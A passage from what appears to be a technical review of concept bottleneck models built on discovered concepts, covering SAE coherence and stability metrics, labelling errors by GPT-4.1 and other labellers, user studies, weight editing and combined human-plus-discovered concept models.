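Coherence was low for all five models, and lower on the two part datasets than on CUB. MSAE had the highest average, but its concepts ranged from fully coherent to completely incoherent. CBMs trained on human labels did not do especially well either. By a similar measure, they scored 46 to 52% on CUB and 34 to 40% on Pascal-Part.

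A second score, the visual polysemanticity score (VPS), looks only at the 15 pictures that activate a concept most. It sorts their region vectors into two to six clusters and measures how well separated the clusters are with the silhouette score. For one picture, this is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other pictures in its own cluster and b the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. If the best clustering has an average silhouette above a chosen threshold, the concept counts as having several visual meanings. VPS is the share of such concepts in a model.

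Alshami and colleagues also ran both measures on 5,000 everyday photographs from a collection called COCO, with a threshold of 0.10:

| Model | Source of the concepts | Coherence | Concepts with several visual meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSAE | Matryoshka SAE | 0.349 | 39% |
| CFM | Matryoshka SAE on patches | 0.267 | 33% |
| D-CBM | clusters of image segments | 0.194 | 38% |
| DN-CBM | ordinary SAE | 0.185 | 62% |
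| SALF-CBM | CLIP scores for regions | 0.160 | 65% |

The two Matryoshka models also had the lowest VPS on the other three datasets. This held when other vision networks replaced DINOv2, at least at low thresholds. At stricter thresholds the differences narrowed and some rankings changed.

Part of this advantage may come from differences in the models' backbones and in how their heat maps are made. MSAE and DN-CBM are the most comparable pair, since both have 6,144 concepts from the same size of CLIP model. But DN-CBM has about 615 active concepts per picture and MSAE has 256, and a unit that is active more often has more chances to respond to something unrelated.

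VPS also can't detect some problems, as an invented example shows. Suppose the vectors for two regions have a similarity of 0.8 if the regions show the same kind of thing and 0.1 if they don't, and distance is 1 minus similarity.

| The unit's 15 strongest pictures | Coherence of these pictures | Best silhouette | Verdict of VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 forked tails | 0.80 | 0 | one meaning |
| 8 forked tails and 7 telephone wires | 0.43 | 0.78 | several meanings |
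| 15 unrelated things | 0.10 | 0 | one meaning |

Fifteen unrelated pictures form no clusters, so the last unit gets a low VPS, like the first, but the two differ in coherence. A low VPS is therefore a good sign only for units whose strongest pictures also resemble each other. Both Matryoshka models at least have higher coherence than the rest.

### When the language score and the image score disagree

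An older measure, concept polysemantic entropy (CPE), relies on words. A vision-language model describes the highlighted region in each of the 15 strongest pictures with a short phrase, and similar phrases are merged. If q is the share of pictures that get a particular phrase and n the number of different phrases, then

CPE = −(Σ q log q) / log n

plus a correction for concepts with very few phrases. A high value means that the descriptions vary. If 12 pictures get "turtle" and three get "shell", CPE is 0.72 before the correction, although the unit may respond to turtle shells every time.

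CPE was high for all five models, and CFM and MSAE were among the worst by this measure. Alshami and colleagues think these results come from flaws in CPE, because a phrase can miss a fine visual detail or cover things that look different, and cutting out the highlighted region can distort it. They introduced VPS because CPE contradicted earlier user studies and their own impression of the pictures.

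That is a reason for caution, since they designed the new measure knowing which result they expected. Two of them, Fischer and Schiele, had also worked on CFM. So they ran a user study in which 45 people judged 60 concepts. The participants agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their judgements had a rank correlation of 0.51 with VPS and 0.18 with CPE.

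This favours VPS, but the statistics look wrong. The reported p-values are 0.023 for VPS and 0.002 for CPE, but with the same 60 concepts, the larger correlation should have the smaller p-value. Alshami and colleagues also note that they did not show the difference between the two correlations to be significant. Even with a correlation of 0.51, VPS and people disagree on many individual concepts.

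CBM-Bench includes two more tests of discovered concepts, but neither gives much information about what the concepts mean. One checks whether an SAE's concept vectors point in different directions. It averages each vector's cosine similarity to all the others, counting negative values as zero, and subtracts the result from 1. All three SAE-based models scored close to 1, but 6,144 random vectors in a 768-dimensional space would score about 0.99. The score would also barely change if two vectors were identical, because each vector is compared with 6,143 others.

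The other test removes concepts one at a time, starting with those that most affect the correct class's score. Accuracy usually dropped sharply after a few removals, so the predictions depended mostly on a few concepts. CFM's accuracy fell more slowly on CUB and PartImageNet. A model whose concepts each detect a single species would lose accuracy fastest.

### Would the same concepts appear again?

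An SAE starts from random weights, so training it again can produce different concept vectors. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured how much they differ. They trained SAEs on the same images four times, changing only the random seed. They then matched the concept vectors from one run one-to-one with those from another, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They call this average the stability.

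| Method, 2,000 concepts from DINOv2 | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| SAE with a penalty on activations | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues suggest that the TopK result means roughly that half the concepts return and the other half are new. The average of 0.54 can't confirm this, since it would be the same if every concept returned in a distorted form. In one example, the best match in another run for the second most important "rabbit" concept had a similarity of only 0.58.

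The two relatives of NMF in the table are much more stable, but they lose far more of the features. Their stability may favour UCBM, which gets its concepts from NMF, although Fel and colleagues did not test CRAFT itself.

To fix this, they make every concept vector a weighted average of real feature vectors, with no negative weights. In the earlier three-photograph example, this rules out (1, 0, −1), one of the two vectors that PCA found, because none of the photographs has a negative feature. But the other vector, (1, 1, 1), is still allowed because it is the average of the vectors for the forked-tail and white-throat photographs, so the rule does not exclude every mixture.

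Averaging over more than a million images is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version in the table lets each concept vector deviate slightly from an average of these centres.

Another test used collages of four objects, such as different gems, to check whether an SAE learns a separate unit for each kind of object. When the best single unit for each object was used to predict whether that object was present, accuracy was 81 to 83% for TopK SAEs and 94 to 96% for the relaxed archetypal SAE.

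### A shared starting point

The stability result did not hold up well. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that every archetypal SAE started with the same cluster centres as its concept vectors, so any two runs were identical before training. The ordinary SAEs they were compared with started from different random vectors. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the archetypal method, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary SAE the same starting point. The distance in their table is 1 minus the stability.

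| SAE trained on DINOv2 features | Distance between two runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, different random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, same start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, same start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The ordinary SAE with a shared start was the most stable of the three, so the restriction to averages was not needed for stability and may have reduced it. Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs from different random starts on features from a small language model. Two runs moved closer together during training but ended about 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs.

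Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the measure. If the feature vectors have a large average, those near it point in similar directions even when they differ in meaning. On DINOv2, the cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.30, which fell to about zero once the overall average was subtracted. Fel and colleagues describe a step that would correct for this, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code.

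The vision part of this rebuttal used only rabbit photographs and one set of training settings. The rebuttal also doesn't overturn the collage result, though the starting point might partly explain that result too.

A fixed starting point is still useful to someone building a CBM, because retraining on slightly different data should then leave most of the explanations recognisable. But that consistency isn't evidence that the concepts belong to the network. Such evidence would require runs with very different starting points to arrive at the same concepts.

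In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung propose a different remedy. An SAE normally learns the weights that detect a concept separately from the vector that rebuilds it. Fixing the dot product of the two at 1 made independent runs agree more for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

Work on language models suggests that a builder might check whether features reappear across training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), many features reappeared across runs when SAEs were trained on GPT-2, but very few did when SAEs were trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Features that did not reappear could still get plausible descriptions, so a sensible name does not prove that a feature will reappear.

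Checking this normally requires several training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which is also not about vision, reports that six statistics from a single run can be used to rank a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The share of stable features depends heavily on the settings. With 64 active units per input, 64% were stable after the longest training, but with 256, almost none were.

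No comparable figures exist for M-CBM. De Santis and colleagues repeated their main experiment with three random seeds, and accuracy on birds varied by only about 0.1 points. But all three runs used the same concept labels, so we can't tell from them whether a new SAE would lead to the same 278 concepts. Their SAE penalizes activations, like the SAE above with a stability of 0.71, but it uses a different backbone and a much smaller dictionary.

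A concept can be real even if it doesn't appear in every run. One run might find "striped", and the next "striped breast" and "striped wing", with both sets describing the features equally well. Switching between the sets would change the explanation for the same sparrow but hardly affect accuracy.

### A shrike named "kramer"

De Santis and colleagues show which concepts contributed most to several CBMs' predictions for a photograph of a great grey shrike. DN-CBM misclassified the bird as a scissor-tailed flycatcher, and its top five concepts were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". It classified a photograph of a bridegroom correctly, and its top two concepts were "bridal" and "couple", but the third was "bejing".

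Names like these arise because DN-CBM gives each unit the nearest word on its list, however far away that word is. The list contains surnames, cities and at least one misspelling, but no phrases such as "black mask across eyes". When the right word is missing, a related one can take its place, as in the earlier example of the bridge that became "prague". Some of these errors are harder to spot. DN-CBM explained one picture of a glacier with "alps" and "everest", which describe what the scene resembles but not necessarily where it is.

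A name can also fit badly because the unit has no clear meaning. Rao and colleagues tested this with a user study. They sorted DN-CBM's units by how close each one's vector was to its name, then sampled from the top, middle and bottom. Participants looked at the pictures that activated a unit most and judged whether the pictures had something in common and, if so, whether the name described it.

People found the SAE units much more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, and their names more accurate. Both fell as the distance between a unit and its name grew, which suggests showing no name when the nearest word is too far away. But some units had a clear common theme and still got the wrong name.

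Rao and colleagues also compared the units with human labels for scene attributes, after removing units that were far from every attribute name. The overlap, measured as the share of items in either set that appeared in both, was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% when CLIP was used directly to match pictures with attribute names. Neither figure is high, and a small gap between them is expected because the SAE was not trained to find these attributes.

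The shrike is a single example, picked by the developers of a competing method, and the methods used different backbones. M-CBM's reasons for it, led by "black mask across eyes", are easier to check, but they are only as accurate as the labels behind them.

### GPT-4.1's labels against people's

CUB is one of the few places where those labels can be compared with human ones. De Santis and colleagues took the 293 bird attributes that at least 50 photographs show and had GPT-4.1 label 25 photographs for each, or 7,325 labels in total. They tried three ways of asking:

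| What GPT-4.1 saw | Agreement with the crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| the attribute's name and a grid of 25 photographs | 65.91% |
| the same, plus 25 reference photographs that show the attribute | 69.46% |
| the reference photographs and one photograph at a time | 74.00% |

M-CBM uses the second method. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the percentages, because the crowdworkers' labels are noisy and attributes such as "red belly" and "rufous belly" are hard to tell apart. The reference photographs in this test were also better than M-CBM's usual ones, because people had confirmed that each one showed the attribute. M-CBM normally uses the 25 pictures that activate the SAE unit most.

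The reference photographs could mislead GPT-4.1 if they also show something else. To test this, De Santis and colleagues replaced 5 of the 25 references with photographs that lacked the attribute but had a different one, and hid another photograph of this kind in the grid to be labelled. If the references misled GPT-4.1, it would wrongly mark the hidden photograph as having the attribute more often than it would other photographs without the attribute.

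It did so 23.2% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.157), and De Santis and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 mainly follows the name. But the test had only 293 hidden photographs, so the result is compatible with a real increase of up to about eight points. It also covered only cases where most of the reference pictures were right. If a unit named "motorcycle racing" really responds to safety equipment, far more than a fifth of its reference pictures could be misleading.

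At a rate of 19.8%, GPT-4.1 would wrongly mark a concept as present in about 100 of every 500 photographs that lack it, though some of these apparent errors will be mistakes by the crowdworkers.

### Agreeing with one's own labels

On birds, as mentioned earlier, M-CBM's detectors ranked images labelled with a concept above images labelled without it far more often than VLG-CBM's did. The full results for this measure, called ROC-AUC, also cover ImageNet and the worst tenth of the concepts:

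| | CUB, all concepts | CUB, worst tenth | ImageNet, all concepts | ImageNet, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CBM | 90.04% | 79.05% | 88.90% | 78.36% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept in every image | 62.03% | 45.60% | not run | not run |

VLG-CBM's worst detectors do no better than guessing. But De Santis and colleagues tested each model on its own concepts, using labels from that model's labeller, so the test cannot detect mistakes the labeller makes consistently. They say that high scores show only that the concepts are "at least internally consistent and learnable".

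M-CBM's test may also have been easier, because GPT-4.1 labelled few borderline images, while Grounding DINO labelled every image for VLG-CBM.

Schmalwasser and colleagues provide a striking example of how misleading such agreement can be. On Elements, their artificial dataset with known concepts, they compared each detector both with the labels it had learned from and with the truth:

| Source of the training labels | Agreement with those labels | Agreement with the truth |
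|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 75% | 98% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% |

The detectors that best matched their own labels were among the worst at detecting the concepts. Detectors trained on labels with random flips had outputs that differed from a quarter of those labels, because they had learned to ignore the flipped ones.

### Why consistent errors do more harm than random ones

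Two people labelling the same 400 photographs for boats could each make 100 mistakes. One might make them at random, while the other labels every boat correctly but also marks every stretch of open water as a boat.

| 100 photographs of | Marked "boat", random errors | Marked "boat", consistent error |
|---|---|---|
| a boat on water | 75 | 100 |
| a boat on a trailer | 75 | 100 |
| water without a boat | 25 | 100 |
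| neither | 25 | 0 |

A detector trained on the random errors learns that pictures with boats are usually marked and the others usually aren't. With a cut-off at one half, it classifies all 400 correctly. A detector trained on the consistent error learns to recognise "boat or water", so it misclassifies every picture of an empty lake.

Schmalwasser and colleagues derive their rule about harmless labelling errors, given earlier, from how detectors are trained. Let p be the detector's prediction for an image, l the label the image was given, t its true label and f the value of one backbone feature. With the usual losses, training ends when the average of (p − l) × f is zero for every feature. For the same detector to be the best one for the true labels, the average of (p − t) × f must also be zero. Subtracting the first average from the second shows that the average of (l − t) × f must be zero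 too. The second labeller's errors break this condition because they all occur on water, and the backbone has features for water. Random flips don't quite meet it either, since they can only lower a "present" label and raise an "absent" one, but this pulls the predictions towards one half without moving them across it.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measure how systematic a labeller's errors are by correlating them with the backbone's features. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so by this criterion they prefer Grounding DINO. Yet its detectors did worst in the earlier test with a fixed rule for the classes, getting 4% right, while DINOv3's got 78%. The correlation alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a labeller.

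Correct labels can also mislead if they come from pictures unlike those the model is used on. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained detectors on abstract patterns that showed the same concepts as the Elements shapes. The detectors were right 98% of the time on the patterns but 77% on the shapes, and the fixed rule then got 21% of the classes right. DN-CBM may face a similar risk, because a unit that responds to one thing in web pictures could respond to something else in close-ups of birds.

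All these experiments used concepts fixed in advance, so applying their results to M-CBM is an inference. The mathematics carries over because M-CBM trains linear detectors on frozen features with one of the usual losses. GPT-4.1 disagreed with the crowdworkers on about 31% of the bird labels. M-CBM's detectors could still be nearly perfect if those disagreements were random, but a much smaller error rate would be enough to spoil a concept if they are consistent, as in the earlier hooked-beak example.

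De Santis and colleagues report how often the labels disagree but not on which photographs. Correlating the disagreements with the backbone's features would help answer the question, and CUB already has the human labels needed. The result would be less clear, though, because the crowdworkers may also have marked what a species usually looks like.

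## Whether people can understand, correct and extend these models

A CBM should let its user understand the reason for a prediction, anticipate how the model will classify other images, correct a wrong concept score and change a bad weight. In the earlier example of the misclassified barn swallow, a birdwatcher should be able to see that the model missed the forked tail, guess that it will fail on other birds with folded tails, and fix the score or the weight. Most user studies of discovered concepts test only whether people can understand the reason for a prediction, or whether they can tell what a single concept stands for.

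### Rating explanations and spotting intruders

Schrodi and colleagues asked ten volunteers to compare explanations from UCBM and Label-free CBM for ImageNet pictures. All ten had a strong background in machine learning, but none worked on concept-based models or had seen a UCBM explanation before. For each of 20 pictures, a volunteer saw the five concepts that contributed most in each model, with a short description and example images, and said which explanation was easier to understand.

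The volunteers preferred UCBM in about 65 to 70% of the 200 comparisons and Label-free CBM in about 15%. The preference was similar for the one-fifth of pictures that both models had misclassified. The volunteers' most common reason, given in 66.5% of cases, was that the concepts were relevant to the prediction.

This evidence concerns preference and comes from only ten people. Someone can find an explanation clear and still wrongly predict what the model will do next. To keep the task simple, Schrodi and colleagues left out the size of each concept's contribution, so the volunteers judged a list of concepts rather than the sum of contributions that determines the predicted class.

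De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, set tasks with right and wrong answers. (Their first author is not the De Santis who developed M-CBM.) Their model, LCBM, learns its concepts without concept labels. They compared it with BotCL, an earlier model of the same kind, in a study where 72 people each answered 18 questions. There were three tasks:

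- find the intruder among five pictures, four of which show the same concept
- choose the picture that belongs with four others
- name a set of pictures in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

With LCBM's concepts, people's accuracy was up to 25% higher at finding intruders and up to 64% higher at completing sets. Different people also gave the same concept more similar names.

A participant can answer correctly without understanding the concept. In one published example, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so a participant can pick it without knowing which difference matters to the model.

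These tasks also use the pictures that activate a concept most strongly. The imaginary unit described earlier responds to 90 photographs of forked tails and misses 910 others. Its strongest pictures would all show forked tails, so people would spot any intruder and agree on the name. They would not learn that the model treats the tail as absent on most birds that have one. Rao and colleagues' study of DN-CBM can't detect this problem either, because it tested whether a unit's strongest pictures had something in common.

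### Whether concepts help people decide

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 705 people made decisions with a model's help. In one study, people sorted ten emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and in the other, they sorted ten photographs of sparrows into two species. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and classified eight of the ten items correctly. The concepts were predefined, so the results apply only indirectly to discovered ones.

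The researchers randomly assigned people to four levels of help. The table gives the main results for the emails:

| Help from the model | Accuracy, all emails | Accuracy, emails the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | |
| predicted class | 81% | 55% |
| predicted class and concepts | 83% | 68% |
| predicted class and concepts that people could change | 83% | |

The overall differences between the three groups with help were not significant, and the model alone would have scored 80%. The concepts made a difference on the emails the model got wrong. The overall figures imply that people who saw only the class and people who also saw fixed concepts were both right about roughly 87% of the emails the model got right. Seeing the concepts therefore seems to have helped people reject wrong advice without making them reject much good advice.

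Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that a CBM can make people more accurate than a prediction alone does, especially if they can change the concepts. But this happened only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actually used the controls. The evidence for the last condition is weaker, because participants chose whether to use the controls, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

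Discovered concepts may often be hard for people to identify, and there are far more of them. UCBM uses about 64 active concepts for a typical bird, although five account for most of the winning score.

People change concepts both to correct mistakes and to see how the model will react. In the expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), each purpose accounted for about half of the changes. Lay participants with an accurate model mostly changed concepts to see how it would react. They made more changes when the model was inaccurate.

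This kind of experiment also works for discovered concepts. A person can lower the score of UCBM's saw-blade concept and see which class the model then predicts, without knowing what the score should be. Such experiments could help people predict the model's behaviour, but none of the studies of discovered concepts described here measured how well people can do that.

### Editing a weight

Schrodi and colleagues used GPT-4o to correct UCBM's mistakes by changing weights in its last layer. In one case, UCBM labelled a tench, a freshwater fish, as an eel. The score was 7.71 for eel and 7.05 for tench, so the tench score had to rise by more than 0.66.

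GPT-4o received the picture, the highest class scores and, for each of the two classes, the five largest contributions and their weights. Its task was to suggest which weights to change, and by how much, without affecting other images. Concept 2088 contributed 5.27 to the tench score and had a weight of 0.34. GPT-4o divided 0.66 by 5.27 and suggested raising the weight by the result, 0.125.

This calculation is wrong, because 5.27 is the concept's score already multiplied by its weight. The score was about 5.27/0.34 = 15.5 (UCBM rescales its cosine similarities, so scores can exceed 1). A weight increase of about 0.66/15.5 = 0.043 would have closed the gap, so GPT-4o suggested almost three times the increase needed.

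Schrodi and colleagues noticed that some suggested changes were too strong and caused new errors, so they multiplied each change by a factor between 0 and 1, which they chose by trying different values on the training images. For the tench, the factor was 0.5. The smaller change still added about 0.97 to the tench score, enough to correct the prediction.

They show three such corrections:

| Prediction before | Prediction after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
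|---|---|---|---|
| volcano | loggerhead sea turtle | 79.322% | 79.322% |
| eel | tench | 79.322% | 79.328% |
| goose | flamingo | 79.322% | 79.326% |

Of the 50,000 test images, the model gets about 10,300 wrong, and the edits produced net gains of zero, three and two images. The edits fixed individual mistakes with little or no overall harm but hardly reduced the total number of errors.

They are also weak evidence that anyone understood the concepts. The prompt identified concepts only by number, and GPT-4o's answer relied on arithmetic, so the same procedure could correct a classifier built on random directions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, by contrast, removed the weight from "dog" to "table" because a dog is not part of a table. A person could edit UCBM in this way, but would first have to work out what a concept's image crops have in common.

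### Correcting a score that has no right value

Correcting a score is simple when anyone can check whether the concept is present. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a detector reports dots on unmarked skin, and the user sets the score to 0. Researchers usually test such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels, as Koh and colleagues did on knee X-rays.

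A discovered concept has no true label, so two people who read UCBM's "motorcycle racing" concept differently would disagree about its score for a photograph of a baseball player. Some concepts have no single correct reading. Schrodi and colleagues looked at the nine best crops for each of 100 random ImageNet concepts and judged that 12 of the concepts mixed several meanings.

Even when a concept's meaning is clear, the user has to choose a number for its score. UCBM's scores are graded, so someone who can see a forked tail doesn't know whether the score should be 0.4 or 0.6. M-CBM makes it easier to decide whether a concept is present, since anyone can check whether a shrike has a black mask. But its scores are standardised detector outputs, so the builder still has to decide which value means "present". One option is the average score of images labelled as having the concept.

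De Santis, Bich and colleagues write that helpful corrections are "non-trivial" without concept labels, so they test harmful ones by switching concepts on or off at random. LCBM's accuracy fell considerably on five of seven datasets and only a little on the other two, one of which contained skin lesions. The drop shows that the predictions depend on the concept scores, but not that a person could improve the predictions by correcting those scores, because scrambling the scores would also harm a model built on random directions.

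*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a model that classifies a picture from a written caption. For pictures from the 20 classes with the most errors, adding the top concept of the correct class to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. But choosing that concept requires knowing the correct class, and a user who already knows the class doesn't need the prediction.

Replacing a model's concept scores with their true values doesn't always help. Almudévar and colleagues found that these corrections made little difference on MPI3D and Shapes3D, their two datasets of simple objects, where the listed concepts give little information about an object's shape. A user who corrects every score on such a list can still get the wrong class, and fixing this requires adding concepts.

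### Adding discovered concepts to a human list

People agree on what a chosen concept means, so they can require and correct it. Discovered concepts can add what is missing from the chosen list.

In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) combined chosen concepts with unsupervised ones before SAEs became popular for this purpose. They compare chosen concepts to the reasons people can put into words, and unsupervised ones to know-how. Their model, CBM-AUC, has one group of units that learns from concept labels and another that learns without them. To keep the second group informative, they train another network to predict whether the units' values and a set of image features come from the same picture.

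An ordinary CBM with 112 human attributes misclassified 19.9% of the bird photographs. Adding 16 unsupervised concepts reduced the error to 18.3%, and adding 144 reduced it to 17.7%. The model also predicted the human attributes slightly better.

The added concepts were harder to interpret. On driving scenes, the heat map for one of them covered traffic signs, signals and the cars in front. Sawada and Nakamura call this concept an entangled set of several concepts and list separating such sets as an open problem.

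### CB-SAE: adding human concepts to a discovered set

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) first train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), then remove its least useful units and add the concepts a user wants. Their SAE has 65,536 units and uses CLIP's features for ImageNet pictures.

Each unit gets two scores. One, the interpretability score, measures how closely the unit's activations across many images match CLIP's ratings of those images for the best-fitting phrase on a list. That phrase becomes the unit's name.

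The steerability score measures whether activating a unit has the effect its name suggests. Kulkarni and colleagues show a blank white image to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They set the unit to a high value, ask LLaVA for one word that describes the image, and measure how close that word's meaning is to the unit's name. For example, a "bread" unit is steerable if activating it makes LLaVA answer "bread".

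| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36% | 25% |
| High interpretability | 20% | 19% |

Only 19% of the units are high on both interpretability and steerability. However, "low" means below the average for all units, so many units were bound to be low. It is more informative that the two measures are only weakly related. About 39% of units are high on interpretability and 44% on steerability, so if the measures were unrelated, 17% would be high on both, which is close to the 19% observed.

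A well-named unit in a language model may therefore fail to produce the effect its name suggests. This doesn't carry over directly to a concept bottleneck model, because the last layer's weights determine exactly how much a change in a concept's score affects each class.

The SAE also lacked many concepts that users might want. It covered 96% of Broden, a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 73% of VLG-CBM's concepts for ImageNet and 28% of 20,000 common English words. Some gaps may come from the naming method, which gives each unit only one name. If "lid" always fits a unit slightly better than "cover", "cover" counts as missing. Many English words also don't describe anything visible.

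The combined model, CB-SAE, keeps the 30,000 units with the highest sum of the two scores. For each concept on the user's list that none of these units represents, it adds a detector and a decoder vector. It then rebuilds the features as

â = b + Σ h_j w_j + Σ c_k v_k

The first sum runs over the retained units, where unit j has activation h_j and decoder vector w_j. The second runs over the five added concepts with the highest scores c_k, where v_k is the decoder vector of concept k.

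Training has three aims. The added part has to restore the reconstruction quality lost by removing units. The new detectors have to match CLIP's ratings, as measured by the same cubed similarity that Label-free CBM uses. The detectors also have to detect the same concepts when applied to the rebuilt features, so that changing a concept's score produces a recognisable change in the features.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested CB-SAE on two versions of LLaVA and on UnCLIP, an image generator. On average, interpretability rose by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. The results for one LLaVA version show where the gains come from:

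| Group of units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Removed units | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained units | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added user concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Complete CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing weak units, which raises the average without improving any remaining unit. The added concepts have the highest interpretability, but the test is biased towards them because they were trained on targets from CLIP and scored with a larger CLIP model. They are less steerable than the retained SAE units.

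Kulkarni and colleagues did not test CB-SAE as an image classifier, so its gains don't show whether a CBM built this way would be accurate or would use the added concepts. CB-SAE also doesn't train a new detector for a concept if a retained unit already has that name. This is a risk for users who need a particular concept, such as "bone spur", because they have to rely on an automatic name for an unsupervised unit. A clinic would do better to train and check a detector for every concept it needs.

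### When human concepts and learned features conflict

Besides filling gaps in a list of concepts, discovered concepts may help resolve apparent contradictions within it. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a missing concept makes the relationships between the listed ones look contradictory.

One example is a person who believes the Earth is flat and locates things by their distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but a diver descending into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once. The person can make sense of this only by adding a third concept, depth.

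To detect such conflicts, Parisini and colleagues compare two human concepts with one direction discovered by an SAE. Each pair gets a similarity between −1 and 1. The three are frustrated if the sign of the similarity between the human concepts differs from the sign of the product of the other two similarities. Here are two invented cases:

| Human concepts A and B | A and discovered direction | B and discovered direction | Product of the last two | Frustrated? |
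|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | yes |
| −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | no |

The first row has the same signs as the diver's case. The size of the product, 0.2, measures how strong the conflict is. For each pair of human concepts, Parisini and colleagues use the discovered direction with the strongest conflict.

Ordinary cosine similarity did not reliably detect frustration in their simulations. They therefore weight directions by their effect on a black-box classifier. The similarity of two directions q and d is qᵀFd, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, where F is the average of

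p(1 − p)ggᵀ

over images the classifier is unsure about. Here p is the predicted probability of the class, and g is the gradient of the class score, which points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Two directions count as similar if they push the classifier's output the same way, and a direction that doesn't affect the output has no influence.

In 600 artificial datasets, conflict between hidden and known concepts, called frustration, made CBMs less accurate at predicting both the class and the known concepts. The black-box model did about equally well whether the hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones or reinforced them, so the conflict had not made the task itself harder.

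Parisini and colleagues also tested CBMs on real photographs of gulls and terns. In these photographs, white upperparts tend to occur with a gull-like shape and with a solid wing pattern, but the solid wing pattern tends to occur without the gull-like shape. A CBM trained on only the first two concepts, white upperparts and gull-like shape, showed more frustration between them than a CBM trained on all three. Adding the wing pattern changed how the model represented the other two concepts. A test on sarcastic headlines gave a similar result.

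The evidence is weak, with p-values of 0.049 in both tests. The researchers also chose the third concept from existing labels because its correlations fitted their definition. The tests therefore don't show that the method can find a useful concept nobody has labelled. If the method discovers a direction that conflicts strongly with two concepts on a doctor's list, the doctor could still examine the pictures that activate that direction and decide whether the list is missing a concept.

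### Whether the chosen concepts do any of the work

A combined model may display the user's concepts while the discovered ones determine the class. An experiment by Sawada and Nakamura shows that this is possible. They kept the number of concepts at 112 but replaced more and more of the human bird attributes with unsupervised concepts. CBM-AUC's classification error barely changed, while an ordinary CBM's error was much higher when attributes were removed without replacement.

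The match between the model's concepts and the human ones declined about as much as in the ordinary CBM, which indicates that the replacements did not reproduce the missing attributes. Unsupervised concepts can thus replace human ones without resembling them. In CBM-AUC, information about the class can also bypass the human concepts through the weights, which a separate part of the network computes anew for every image.

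Listing the largest contributions doesn't settle the matter, as an invented example shows:

| Concept | Barn swallow | Tree swallow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue back (chosen) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| forked tail (chosen) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| unit 17 (discovered) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| class score | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

The chosen concepts supply 3.4 of the barn swallow's 4.9 points, or 69%. But the blue back adds the same amount to both species, so the chosen concepts account for only 0.2 of the 1.4 points that separate them, and unit 17 accounts for the other 1.2. An explanation should therefore show how much the chosen concepts and the other units each contribute to the difference between the leading classes.

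Another check is to change chosen concept scores and see whether the prediction changes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that if a model bypasses its bottleneck, its predictions should improve less when it is given correct concept values and worsen less when it is given wrong ones. On the bird photographs, a concept embedding model, which passes a whole vector for each concept, improved less with true concept values than an ordinary CBM. The paper treats this as a measure of responsiveness, not a direct measure of leakage.

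A bypass can also make corrections less effective. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' tests, removing a misleading concept helped their hybrid model, which has a bypass, less than the model without one. De Santis and colleagues argue for discovering concepts instead, partly to avoid the need for such uninterpretable additions.

A discovered unit is still easier to examine than a bypass made of raw features, because people can look at the pictures that activate it most and see its contribution to each class. A builder could also limit the influence of discovered units by training the last layer on the chosen concepts first, then freezing those weights and using the discovered units only to correct the remaining errors. This would prevent the discovered units from replacing the chosen concepts where those concepts are sufficient, but it would not stop leakage through the chosen concepts' scores.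 If a "forked tail" detector really recognises barn swallows, the model's explanation would still attribute the prediction to the tail.

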